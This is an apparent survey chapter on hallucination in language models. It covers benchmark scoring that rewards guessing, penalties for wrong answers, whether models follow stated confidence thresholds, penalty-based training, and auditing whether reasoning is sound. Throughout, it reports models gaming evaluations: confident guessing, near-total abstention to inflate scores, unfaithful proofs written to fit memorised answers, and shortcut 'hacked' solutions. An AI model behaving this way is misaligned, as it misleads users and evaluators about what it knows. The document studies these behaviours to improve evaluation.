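Here *v* is the ratio of valid to erroneous responses, which is tiny for birthdays. The term *δ* measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, and ordinary training tends to make it small. The factor of 2 appears because valid statements and errors each make up half of the test. Where facts follow no pattern, no classifier can do well on the test, so the model must also make mistakes when it writes.

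A related theorem links the error rate to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen only once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed.

These results apply to a model straight after this first stage of training, and later stages can teach it to abstain. They also don't explain every kind of error. For example, models have often invented references to books and articles, even though books and articles usually appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the models store such information poorly. The argument about grading requires only that models are sometimes unsure, which nobody disputes.

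**Guessing beats abstaining.** A right-or-wrong grader gives every abstention zero and accepts at least one other response, so some response must have a chance above zero of being accepted. Giving that response has a higher expected score than abstaining. This holds for any model, including one that can search the web, unless the benchmark accepts an abstention as the right answer, as some do for deliberately unanswerable questions.

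The proof doesn't show that the gain from guessing is large. A blind guess earns an average of 0.25 points on a four-option question, but only 0.003 on a question asking for someone's birthday. On SimpleQA, o4-mini attempted 60.6 percentage points more of the questions than GPT-5-mini and answered 4.6 percentage points more of them correctly, or about one extra correct answer for every 13 extra attempts. The incentive to guess is therefore much stronger on multiple-choice tests such as GPQA than on questions with thousands of possible answers.

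In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four well-known leaderboards, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, HLE and the programming test SWE-bench. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a response that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 points, and a fair one with problems such as factual errors gets 5 or 6. A made-up answer could therefore score higher than "I don't know".

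Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and one of the four leaderboards had already stopped updating. But the sample includes tests that the largest developers use to present their models. Announcements often give a single accuracy figure even for SimpleQA, which records abstentions separately.

According to the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, accuracy on AA-Omniscience made up 10% of Artificial Analysis' overall Intelligence Index in early November 2026, and one minus the hallucination rate made up another 5%. With these weights, model A would earn 6.0 index points and model B 9.2. A developer can therefore now improve a model's score in a prominent ranking by teaching it to abstain, although this part of the index is small.

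HLE reports calibration error alongside accuracy, but this doesn't remove the incentive either. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question wrongly, state 0% confidence each time, and have a calibration error of zero.

The premise that scores shape the models has the least direct support. Kalai and colleagues tested whether scoring by accuracy would discourage a developer from adopting a simple method of reducing errors. In this method, the model answers each SimpleQA question twice and then judges whether the answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer, and if not, it abstains.

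| Model | Accuracy without the method | Accuracy with it | Score at penalty 1 without it | Score at penalty 1 with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method for all four models, and one who used a penalty of 1 would adopt it for all four. This shows which choice each score favours, but not that any developer has rejected such a method for this reason. The experiment also involved no training, so it can't show how much of the models' guessing comes from how benchmarks are graded.

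GPT-5-mini is evidence against a strong version of the premise. It abstained on 63% of SimpleQA questions, even though almost every major benchmark gave no credit for abstaining when OpenAI released it. Ravikumar considers a similar objection, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all made their models better at abstaining through honesty training, without any benchmark reform. He replies that such training narrows the gap but can't close it while the rankings favour guessing. His main evidence is that Kirichenko and colleagues measured a fall in abstention after reasoning training, but they compared only two pairs of models.

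The argument therefore shows that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing and that most major benchmarks used it in 2025. This grading plausibly encourages models to guess, but developers clearly also respond to other pressures, such as complaints from users who received false answers.

### Choosing a penalty

Benchmark designers who penalise wrong answers must decide how large the penalty should be. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the harm from a mistake depends on how the answer is used, and contrast a made-up meaning for an acronym with a wrong capacity limit for a lift. A confidence threshold of 50% would be too strict for a person collecting ideas for a crossword and far too lenient for a nurse checking a dose. Mistakes on the same question also differ in severity, but a fixed penalty deducts as many points for a dose that is 2% too high as for one that is ten times too high.

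Ravikumar rescored the published 2024 SimpleQA results to show how much the choice matters. The table gives percentages of all questions, with each model's rank in brackets.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 (1) | 48.1 | −5.4 (1) | −53.5 (5) |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 (2) | 60.8 | −22.6 (6) | −83.4 (6) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 (3) | 36.1 | −7.2 (2) | −43.3 (3) |
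| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5 (4) | 36.9 | −13.4 (3) | −50.3 (4) |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6 (5) | 90.5 | −81.9 (8) | −172.4 (8) |
| o1-mini | 8.1 (6) | 63.4 | −55.3 (7) | −118.7 (7) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7 (7) | 19.3 | −13.6 (4) | −32.9 (1) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 (8) | 19.6 | −14.5 (5) | −34.1 (2) |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 67% drops o1-preview from first place to fifth and lifts Claude 3 Sonnet from fourth to first, so no single ranking is right for every use.

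Ravikumar's solution is to publish scores for a range of thresholds, so that readers can choose the one that fits how they weigh wrong answers against missing ones. Every sensible set of points for right, wrong and missing answers is equivalent to some threshold, so the range covers all of them. Evaluators can compute these scores from existing responses without running the models again. However, a model that was not told about the penalty could not adapt to it.

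Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. The question might say, for example, that a mistake loses 3 points and that the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. (The preprint gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but the formula and the published version give 3.) Even an arbitrary penalty is then fair, as in an exam that prints its marking scheme, and one model can do best at every threshold by adapting to it. They acknowledge that real users seldom state a threshold. Open rubrics also help only if models follow them, and *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) found that small open models hardly did.

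An evaluator can avoid choosing a penalty by asking for a probability with each answer. If a model states a confidence *q*, the evaluator treats it as answering at every threshold below *q* and abstaining at every threshold above. On Terven and colleagues' scale, the model's average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is *q* − *q*²/2 if the answer is right and −*q*²/2 if it is wrong, so its best strategy is to state the true probability that it is right. A confidence of 90% scores 0.495 if the answer is right and −0.405 if it is wrong, while a confidence of 50% scores 0.375 or −0.125.

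Averaged over a whole benchmark, this score is half the difference between accuracy and the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. HLE already collects a confidence for every answer, so its organisers could calculate this score without new tests. However, it weights every threshold equally, including many that a hospital, for example, would never consider.

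A penalty for wrong answers also makes faulty questions distort scores more, because a correct answer that doesn't match an incorrect reference answer loses points instead of earning none.

### Scoring well by rarely answering

A model that never answers scores zero at any penalty, which can be enough to rank high. On AA-Omniscience in 2025, it would have placed fourth among the 36 models tested. On the 2024 SimpleQA results, it would have beaten all eight models at a penalty of 1 or 2. Ravikumar accepts this ranking as a guide to decisions, because a user who loses more from a wrong answer than from no answer is better off without a model that scores below zero. But he calls the ranking useless as a measure of capability.

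A model that answers a few easy questions can do even better. With a penalty of 9, a model that gets 10 questions right and abstains on 90 scores 10, while a model that gets 81 right and 9 wrong scores zero, despite giving more than eight times as many correct answers. In a real example, Claude 3 Sonnet ranked first at a penalty of 2. It answered a quarter of the questions and got fewer than a quarter of those right, but the other models lost more points for wrong answers.

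Few models have abstained this much on AA-Omniscience. Jackson and colleagues found that the model that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%. But the developers of these models had mostly been competing on accuracy. If penalised scores became the main basis for comparison, developers would have a reason to make their models abstain more, and these early figures might not predict how later models behave.

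Reporting coverage alongside the score reveals this strategy. Ravikumar also recommends reporting abstention and accuracy on attempted items separately for each group of questions, with the groups matched for difficulty. A model might answer most medical questions in English but abstain on most of the same questions in Swahili. An overall abstention rate would hide this difference, and the penalised score might still look good.

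The evaluator can also run the benchmark again with instructions to answer every question. Plain accuracy is the better measure for this run because its purpose is to find out what the model knows. Evaluators who test for dangerous knowledge need this second figure too.

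## Whether models follow a stated scoring rule

A penalty for wrong answers tests a model's judgement only if the penalty affects which questions the model answers. If the model abstains on the same questions at every penalty, a larger penalty only changes its score.

### What compliance requires

A model complies with a stated threshold if it answers exactly when its own probability of being correct is above that threshold. Suppose a model's chances on three questions are 60%, 80% and 95%. It should answer all three at a threshold of 50%, two at 75% and one at 90%.

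According to Moon, following a stated scoring rule improves a model's score only if the model is allowed to abstain, compares the rule's threshold with its probability of being correct, and has a usable estimate of that probability. An overconfident model can therefore follow the rule perfectly and still lose points.

Evaluators can't see a model's estimate of whether its answer is correct, but they can check whether its behavior is consistent with the scoring rule. If the estimates don't depend on the threshold, a model that follows the rule should never answer a larger share of questions when the threshold rises, and it should not answer a question at 90% that it declined at 50%. Passing these checks doesn't prove that a model follows the rule, since a model that always abstains passes both.

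### Large models under a stated penalty

Kalai and colleagues tried their open rubric, which states the scoring in the question, on SimpleQA. The four models abstained more as the threshold rose. Stating a penalty of 1 also improved every model's score, most of all for Grok 4, which went from 0.02 to 0.22 points per question. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, however, all four would have done better by never answering. The table gives points per question, with the last two columns as Moon quotes them:

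| Model | Threshold 50% (penalty 1) | Threshold 75% (penalty 3) | Threshold 90% (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

If Gemini 3 Pro answered every question at the 90% threshold, its score of −1.50 means that 75% of its answers were right. If it answered fewer, the share was lower. By the same calculation, at most 77% to 80% of the other three models' answers were right. Faulty questions explain little of the shortfall. At a penalty of 9, each faulty question can lower a model's total by 10 points, so the estimated 3% of SimpleQA questions that are faulty would lower the average score by about 0.3.

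Kalai and colleagues interpret the negative scores as overconfidence, but the scores alone can't show whether the models were overconfident or had reasonable estimates and applied the threshold loosely.

Earlier models responded much less to stated penalties. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The prompts scored "I don't know" as zero and asked the models to maximise their expected reward. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure.

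On the 1,273 MedQA questions, no model abstained at any penalty, although they got between 6% and 36% of the questions wrong. At the highest penalty, a model with 90% accuracy would lose about nine points per question on average. Models were more cautious on GPQA, where GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% with no penalty to 20.8% at a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. Both should still have abstained far more often, since no model got more than about three-quarters of these questions right.

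In one transcript from GSM8K, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that abstaining was the safest choice and then answered anyway. In the question, Adrien earned $40,000 four years ago, 30% more than Lylah, and his salary has since risen by 40%. Both salaries "increased simultaneously", but the question doesn't state how much Lylah's rose. Mohamadi and colleagues list the model's total of $99,076.92 as wrong, but it is correct if Lylah's salary also rose by 40%, so the model may have lost the point because the question is ambiguous.

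### The effect of one line of formatting

Moon tested whether a rise in abstention comes from the threshold or from the wording around it. The main experiment used 12 open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They were checkpoints (saved versions) from three stages of training in each of four model families: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. Each model answered the same 500 short factual questions with and without a scoring rule, and with and without one extra line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." These are the average abstention rates:

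| Prompt | No scoring rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 without it, although a model following the rule would not abstain less as the threshold rose. The line raised abstention by 50 points even when there was no penalty, so an evaluator who compared only the 4% with the 91% might wrongly conclude that the penalty had made the models careful.

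Other changes of wording also affected abstention more than the threshold value did. At the same 75% threshold, average abstention was 24% when the prompt gave the rule as point penalties, and 35% and 10% for two paraphrases. It was 55% when the prompt gave no threshold and just allowed the models to say "I don't know".

With the extra line, abstention was already so high at 50% that it had little room to rise. This can't be the whole explanation, because abstention didn't rise without the line either. Four other open models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line, and their abstention rates also rose by at most 3.4 points.

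Individual decisions were also inconsistent. Without the line, the models reversed themselves on an average of 13.5% of questions, declining at one threshold and answering at a higher one. For the released version of OLMo 3, the figure was 40.1%. Small changes in the prompt may have reversed some borderline decisions, and a stated threshold could also change a model's estimate of its chances of being correct.

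With the line, reversals fell to 2%. The models then behaved much like a model that follows the rule but thinks nearly all its answers have less than a 50% chance of being right. That belief would be too pessimistic, because a filter based on the models' own confidence, adjusted to match their actual accuracy, released answers to 46% of the questions at the 50% threshold, and 71% of those answers were right.

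### Giving the model its probability

A model might fail to follow the scoring rule because it can't estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. To test this, Moon showed each model its own answer to a question, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 70%, for example, the model should answer when the threshold is 50% and abstain when it is 90%.

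Moon scored how models responded to the threshold on a scale where 1 means following the rule perfectly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. The 12 models averaged 0.037. A model that responds gradually instead of switching at the threshold also scores below 1, but a moderately gradual response would still score about 0.2. When Moon removed the question and answer and left only the probabilities, the average rose to 0.182, so the models applied the rule somewhat better in the abstract than to their own answers.

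For some models, this test doesn't isolate how they use the threshold. The Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 models weighted their own confidence about as heavily as the stated probability, so they may have treated that probability as unreliable.

A model that passes the test may still not follow the scoring rule in ordinary use. The larger Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 scored 0.46 and 0.31 on the test, but with the extra line, their abstention on real questions rose by only 3.4 and 2.6 points when the threshold went from 50% to 90%.

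### Training with penalties

One remedy is to apply the penalty during training, as Mohamadi and colleagues do in a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. The model tries many problems, and reinforcement learning strengthens the behaviour that earns more reward. The reward is the score with a fixed penalty for wrong answers.

They trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B, each with a different penalty, and tested them on 2,538 hard competition mathematics problems. The last two columns, calculated from the published rates, give points per 100 problems:

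| Penalty in training | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 77 | −26 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 81 | 25 |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 77 | 30 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 60 | 35 |

The most cautious copy gave about three fewer right answers for each wrong answer it avoided, compared with the copy trained without a penalty. That improves the score at a penalty of 10 but lowers it at a penalty of 1. The reported scores are probably slightly too high, because Mohamadi and colleagues chose which checkpoint of each copy to report using the same problems they scored it on.

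Training can also make a model abstain too often. In a separate experiment with logic puzzles, a smaller model trained at a penalty of 20 learned to abstain on everything. At a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% early in training and later fell back to about 10%.

These copies show that training can teach a model when to abstain, but not that it can teach a model to follow a stated rule. Each copy was trained with only one penalty, so it could have learned when to abstain without using the number in the prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues therefore trained another copy with penalties that varied by problem and were stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose with the penalty, but by only 8 percentage points across the range of penalties, compared with 34 across the separate copies. A copy trained at the fixed average penalty of 3.6 did slightly better overall, so the copy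 trained with varying penalties seems to have treated the variation partly as noise.

Moon had a similar problem when training OLMo 3. After training on examples at thresholds of 50% and 90%, the model answered 31% of questions at 50%, but only 17% at 30%, a more lenient threshold that was not in its training. After training on four thresholds, it answered more questions at more lenient thresholds, as it should. Even then, adding the request "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share of questions it answered at a 75% threshold from about 5% to 93%.

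Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B at thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%, tested it at 65% and 85%, and found no consistent gain. They used only 504 training questions, so more training might have worked better.

### Applying the threshold from outside

A program, rather than the model, can apply the threshold. It gets an answer to every question, estimates the chance that each answer is right, and releases only the answers whose estimated chance is above the threshold. Raising the threshold then can't increase the share of questions answered.

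To get the estimates, Moon asked each model in a new conversation whether its answer was correct, and read the probability it assigned to "True". These raw probabilities were too high, and using them at a threshold of 75% scored worse than always abstaining. Moon therefore recalibrated them on questions with known answers. For example, if only 60% of the answers given a probability of 95% are right, the program treats 95% as 60%.

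The recalibrated filter released answers to 46%, 17% and 4% of questions at thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, respectively. At the 50% threshold, it scored 0.13 points per question higher than the extra line in the prompt. At 75%, its lead was 0.02 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

The filter worked less well on unfamiliar questions. When Moon calibrated it on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects, the filter scored worse at the 75% threshold than always abstaining would have. Terven and colleagues also calibrated their answer selector on TriviaQA, which may be why it too scored worse than always abstaining on their second set of questions.

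An expert benchmark would therefore need a separate set of similar questions with reliable reference answers. For the released OLMo 3, 200 questions were enough for the filter to gain points at a threshold of 75%, but 100 were too few. If 15% of the reference answers were wrong, even a model that was always right would appear right only about 85% of the time, and the filter would withhold all its answers at a threshold of 90%.

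Mohamadi and colleagues compared the two remedies on the mathematics problems by training another copy of the model to state its confidence and applying the threshold to that confidence. This approach matched Reinforced Hesitation when wrong answers carried no penalty and scored lower when they did. However, a single model with an outside threshold can be used with every penalty, whereas Reinforced Hesitation works best with a separately trained model for each.

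An outside threshold also makes the benchmark measure the model and the filter together, so evaluators should report that score separately from the score for the model's own decisions.

### What a benchmark should report

An abstention rate at one threshold is weak evidence of whether a model follows the scoring rule. Evaluators can run the same questions with no rule and at two or more widely separated thresholds, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. The difference in abstention rates between thresholds shows the effect of the stated number, and the difference from the no-rule version shows the effect of mentioning scoring at all. Repeating the test with a second wording shows how much the results depend on phrasing.

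The published results should include the share of questions on which the model reversed itself. They should also give coverage and accuracy on attempted questions at each threshold, which show whether the model did better than it would have by abstaining on every question.

Evaluators can also check whether the model chose the right questions to answer. If it answered 40 out of 100, they can compare its accuracy on those with its accuracy on the 40 it was most confident about. But in Moon's tests, the result varied between models and depended on the grader and on how the analysis handled answers that changed between prompts.

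Evaluators should also report the rule they use to recognise abstentions. For one reasoning model, a language model grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions, while a program that looked for phrases such as "not sure" in the first sentence counted 1%.

### From small models to large ones

Moon's results don't apply directly to the largest models. On 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, none of the four released small models abstained detectably more at a 90% threshold than at 75%, whereas Kalai and colleagues' four large models abstained more as the threshold rose. Size also seemed to help in Moon's test with supplied probabilities, where the larger model responded more in three families.

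However, a model can score well without following the stated rule. The 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 scored 0.33 points per question at a threshold of 75%, well above the score for always abstaining. It was fairly good at choosing which questions to answer, but raising the threshold from 50% to 90%, which should have made it abstain more, slightly lowered its abstention rate from 40% to 37%.

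Some commercial models are also sensitive to wording. Kim and Jung removed the correct option from questions that six GPT and Gemini models could reliably answer. Raising the penalty for choosing an invalid option from 0.5 to 2 changed how often each model chose one by at most 1.5 percentage points. Explicitly instructing the models to abstain if no option was correct lowered that rate by 8 to 30 points compared with stating the penalty alone. Abstaining was the right choice at every penalty, so the penalty's weak effect isn't evidence that the models failed to follow the scoring rule.

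Newer models score much higher than earlier ones when wrong answers carry a fixed penalty. On AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-6 Astra scores 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 43, compared with 4.8 for the best model in the first results. The penalty is always 1, so these scores don't show how the models respond to other penalties. Claude Fable 5.1, with an older model answering when its filters intervene, gets 67% of the questions right, which implies about 24% are wrong. With the same answers and a penalty of 3, it would score about −5, so it would have to answer more selectively to beat the score of 0 for never answering.

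## How the reasoning behind an answer is audited

A model can earn a point under any of these scoring rules even if its explanation is wrong. Suppose it answers 5 to the question about the injected drug and the blocked liver enzyme, and explains that blocking the enzyme lets five times as much of the drug through the gut wall. The answer matches the reference, but an injected drug reaches the blood without passing through the gut wall, so the same reasoning would give wrong answers for other injected drugs.

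A reasoning audit examines a model's explanation separately from its answer. Auditors may check whether the steps are valid, whether the cited evidence supports the claims, or whether the explanation reflects how the model reached its answer (faithfulness). *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and reports, treats these as separate questions because an explanation can pass one check and fail another. For example, a model may make a true statement about a drug but cite a paper that doesn't contain it, or give a valid but unfaithful proof by memorising the answer and then writing a proof to fit.

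### Right and wrong answers, sound and unsound reasoning

In the table below, reasoning is sound if its facts are correct and the information available to the model justifies each step. The ex-smoker example comes from *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on the Spanish exam for doctors entering specialist training. The other examples are invented.

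| | Sound reasoning | Unsound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | The kidneys still provide 20% of the drug's clearance, so exposure rises by a factor of 1 / 0.2 = 5. | An ex-smoker's fingertips have recently become swollen, a sign called clubbing. The model correctly picks lung cancer, but rules out pulmonary fibrosis because it doesn't usually cause clubbing. In fact, it is a classic cause. |
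| Wrong answer | Blood tests point to myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone marrow disorder, and the model diagnoses it. A marrow sample that the model never saw shows acute leukaemia. | Losing 80% of clearance adds 80% to exposure, so the factor is 1.8. |

In medicine, sound reasoning can often lead to a wrong answer, because the available findings usually make a diagnosis likely but not certain. In mathematics, this happens only if the model miscopies its own result.

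A model can reason logically from a false fact to a wrong answer. *From Small to Large* compares two Qwen models on the same medical exam question. Both wrote fluent, confident explanations of about the same length, but the smaller model started from a false anatomical fact and reasoned its way to the wrong option. An auditor who checked only whether each step followed from the last would have missed the error. For *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2025), physicians judged separately whether each answer used the relevant details of the case, whether it contained mistakes of medical knowledge, and whether it contained mistakes of logic. They found that missing knowledge was the main weakness.

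### Marking the first wrong step

The simplest way to audit a long solution is to find its first mistake. An expert divides the solution into steps, reads from the beginning, and stops at the first step that is false or doesn't follow. Later steps may depend on that mistake, so marking them too could count the same mistake several times. The instructions in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) apply this method even to solutions with a correct final answer, and count guessing and skipped steps as flaws, along with errors of logic and arithmetic.

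In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) reproduce a model's solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. The problem asks for every pair of functions *f* and *g* on the positive integers that satisfies a given equation. The only such pair is *f*(*n*) = *n* and *g*(*n*) = 1. The model tries two other pairs, shows that they fail, and then proposes the right pair without deriving it. It checks the equation only for *n* = 1 before declaring the pair a solution. Then, while trying to rule out other pairs, it claims that applying *f* twice to *n* gives *n*², when it gives *n*.

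The auditor would stop at the step where the model checks only *n* = 1. The unexplained proposal before that step isn't a mistake, since a guess followed by a complete proof would be a valid solution.

Marking the first wrong step doesn't distinguish serious flaws from minor ones. Mang and colleagues sorted the flaws behind one small model's correct answers into six types. In one of their examples, a model gets 1/4 from 16/64 by canceling the sixes, a method that has to be replaced because it would fail for almost any other fraction. In another, it finds *x* = −5 instead of 5, a sign error that doesn't affect the answer because the question asks only for the absolute value.

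### Scoring reasoning with a rubric

A rubric can give these flaws different weights. *RefGrader* (2025) uses the 0-to-7 scale of mathematical olympiads. On this scale, a proof with the right main idea and one small but real gap earns 5 points. Its instructions also list fallacies to look for, such as proving a general claim from examples or assuming the conclusion.

The grader still has to score only the reasoning that is written down. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes a student's solution that reached the correct area but left out steps that the rubric required, including rejecting an invalid condition and stating that the answer was unique. The expert gave it 9 points out of 14. A Gemini model filled in the missing algebra by working back from the correct result, and gave full marks.

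The clinical rubric R-IDEA gives up to 4 points for summarising the patient's findings and up to 2 points each for listing possible diagnoses in order of priority, explaining how the findings lead to them, and considering alternatives. A total of 6 or more out of 10 counts as high-quality reasoning.

Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) used this rubric in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, which tested 32 models on 20 invented cases of blood cancer. In each case, the model had to request test results one at a time over three rounds. Of the 1,008 pieces of reasoning they audited, 91% scored at least 6. Yet the models' average accuracy over diagnosis, alternative diagnoses and treatment was only 56%.

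Much of this gap arose because the models stopped requesting information too early. In the last round, they obtained only 26% of the available results and often missed the genetic tests that determine the exact type of leukaemia. They could interpret the results they had obtained well and still reach an incomplete diagnosis. The rubric scores may also be somewhat too high, because Claude Opus 4.6 assigned them, two of the three highest-scoring models were also Claude models, and one of the researchers checked only 50 of the scores.

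*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) found a much closer connection between answers and reasoning. In 3,033 combinations of a case and a model, the scores for diagnosis and reasoning never differed by three points or more. This shows that good diagnoses came with good justifications. It doesn't establish the paper's stronger conclusion, that the models weren't just matching superficial patterns, because a justification scored well if it cited the relevant patient data and resembled an expert panel's reasoning. A model could recognise a familiar pattern and then write a textbook justification for it.

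Scoring each kind of criterion separately helps reveal weak reasoning that good presentation can hide. In *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models*, the three models met every criterion for style and seven of the eight for following instructions, but only 28% to 42% of the 123 criteria for clinical reasoning.

### How far auditors agree

The best evidence on human auditors comes from *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025). Thirteen judges, who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it, graded 5,062 proofs written by language models. About a tenth of the proofs went to two judges, who agreed 90.4% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, each judge was wrong about 5% of the time. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, so clearer instructions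 would not have prevented them.

Dekoninck and colleagues also tested models as judges on 292 of the proofs. GPT-5 agreed with the human verdicts 89.3% of the time. Since about 5% of those verdicts are probably wrong, GPT-5's real accuracy was about 94%, again assuming independent mistakes. Weaker models were much less useful. GPT-4.1 scored 61%, below the 64% a judge would have scored by rejecting every proof, since only 36% of the proofs were correct.

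A model shouldn't audit its own work. OpenAI's o3 correctly judged 77% of its own proofs, compared with 85% to 88% of the proofs by each of three other models. But using a different model isn't always enough. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reports that several cheaper checkers were too inaccurate or favoured the proofs of certain models.

Polished writing can mislead model checkers. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) examines 50 solutions on which its automated grader clearly disagreed with experts. The grader sometimes treated a false claim as a missing detail, even when the whole proof depended on it. It also gave credit for elaborate constructions without checking that they worked. Stricter instructions may help. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) includes one prompt that requires the checker to stop at the first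 error or unjustified leap, and another that requires it to reject any proof that applies a theorem without checking its conditions.

Mathematicians can avoid most of these problems by having the model write its proof in a formal language such as Lean, though no such language exists for medical diagnoses. A computer checks every step of the proof, and a person only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

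### Right answers that rest on flawed reasoning

Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues measured how often this happens in medicine, using four open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. For every option in a question, each model had to say whether to choose it and give a one-sentence clinical reason. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, compared each reason with a physician's published commentary and labelled it as the same, different but valid, or wrong. The researchers used 108 questions on which the physician had agreed with the official answer.

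Gemma-3-27B rejected at least one wrong option for an unsound reason in 13% of the questions it answered correctly. The rate was 15% for MedGemma-27B, 19% for Qwen3-14B and 38% for Qwen3-8B. The models were as confident in these answers as in their other correct ones, so confidence does not help identify unsound reasoning.

These figures are less alarming considering that a model has three chances to make such a mistake on a question with three wrong options. A 5% chance of a mistake on each option would affect about 14% of answers. A model can also reject one option for a bad reason and still choose the right one for a good reason.

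The judge made mistakes, and no physician has checked its grades. In one question, an option stated that a patient with advanced kidney disease was unlikely to have much protein in the urine. The models rejected it for the same reason as the physician, that a high level was likely, but the judge marked this reasoning as wrong for three of the four models. With only 60 to 79 correct answers per model, one such error can raise a model's rate by one or two percentage points.

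Earlier work found the same problem in a large model. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jin and colleagues, in which GPT-4V gave flawed explanations for over a third of the medical image questions it answered correctly.

Dekoninck and colleagues had people grade the proofs behind correct final answers to recent math competition problems. When they required a valid proof as well as a correct answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its accuracy and o3 lost almost 30%, although their final-answer scores had been similar.

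Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, studied newer models and applied a different standard. They asked whether a solution carried out the reasoning the problem was meant to test, and called it hacked if it took a shortcut, such as guessing a formula and checking that it fits. They audited 3,528 solutions by 11 models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Among the answers that earned a point, GPT-4.1 had the largest share of hacked solutions, at 44.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest, at 8.2%.

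A hacked solution can still be valid. One of the problems asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model takes the sixth root, which is about 200,162, and tries nearby primes until the product matches. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the model searched instead of deriving the answer from number theory. But the search proves the answer, because a whole number can be written as a product of primes in only one way, so the method is legitimate even though the question's author hadn't intended it.

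The percentages are also uncertain because a panel of three language models did the auditing. Ren and colleagues compared the panel's verdicts on 300 solutions with specialists' labels, one label per solution, and found that they agreed 75.4% of the time. A panel that never flagged anything would have agreed with the specialists about 65% of the time, because they considered that share of the solutions clean.

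The panel missed 39% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. With these error rates, false alarms outnumber misses whenever fewer than about 30% of solutions are hacked. Ren and colleagues' conclusion that their figures are lower bounds is therefore true only where hacks are more common than that, and the figures of around 20% for most of the stronger models could be too high. Gemini's 8.2% is low partly because Gemini was on the panel and couldn't judge its own solutions, so the other two members both had to agree before flagging one.

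Ren and colleagues also told three models to avoid shortcuts and allowed them to abstain. Under the strictest instructions, the models abstained on 22.5% of the problems, and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of answers that were correct and free of shortcuts fell from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came from losing answers that relied on shortcuts, but about two-fifths came from losing solutions that the panel considered sound.

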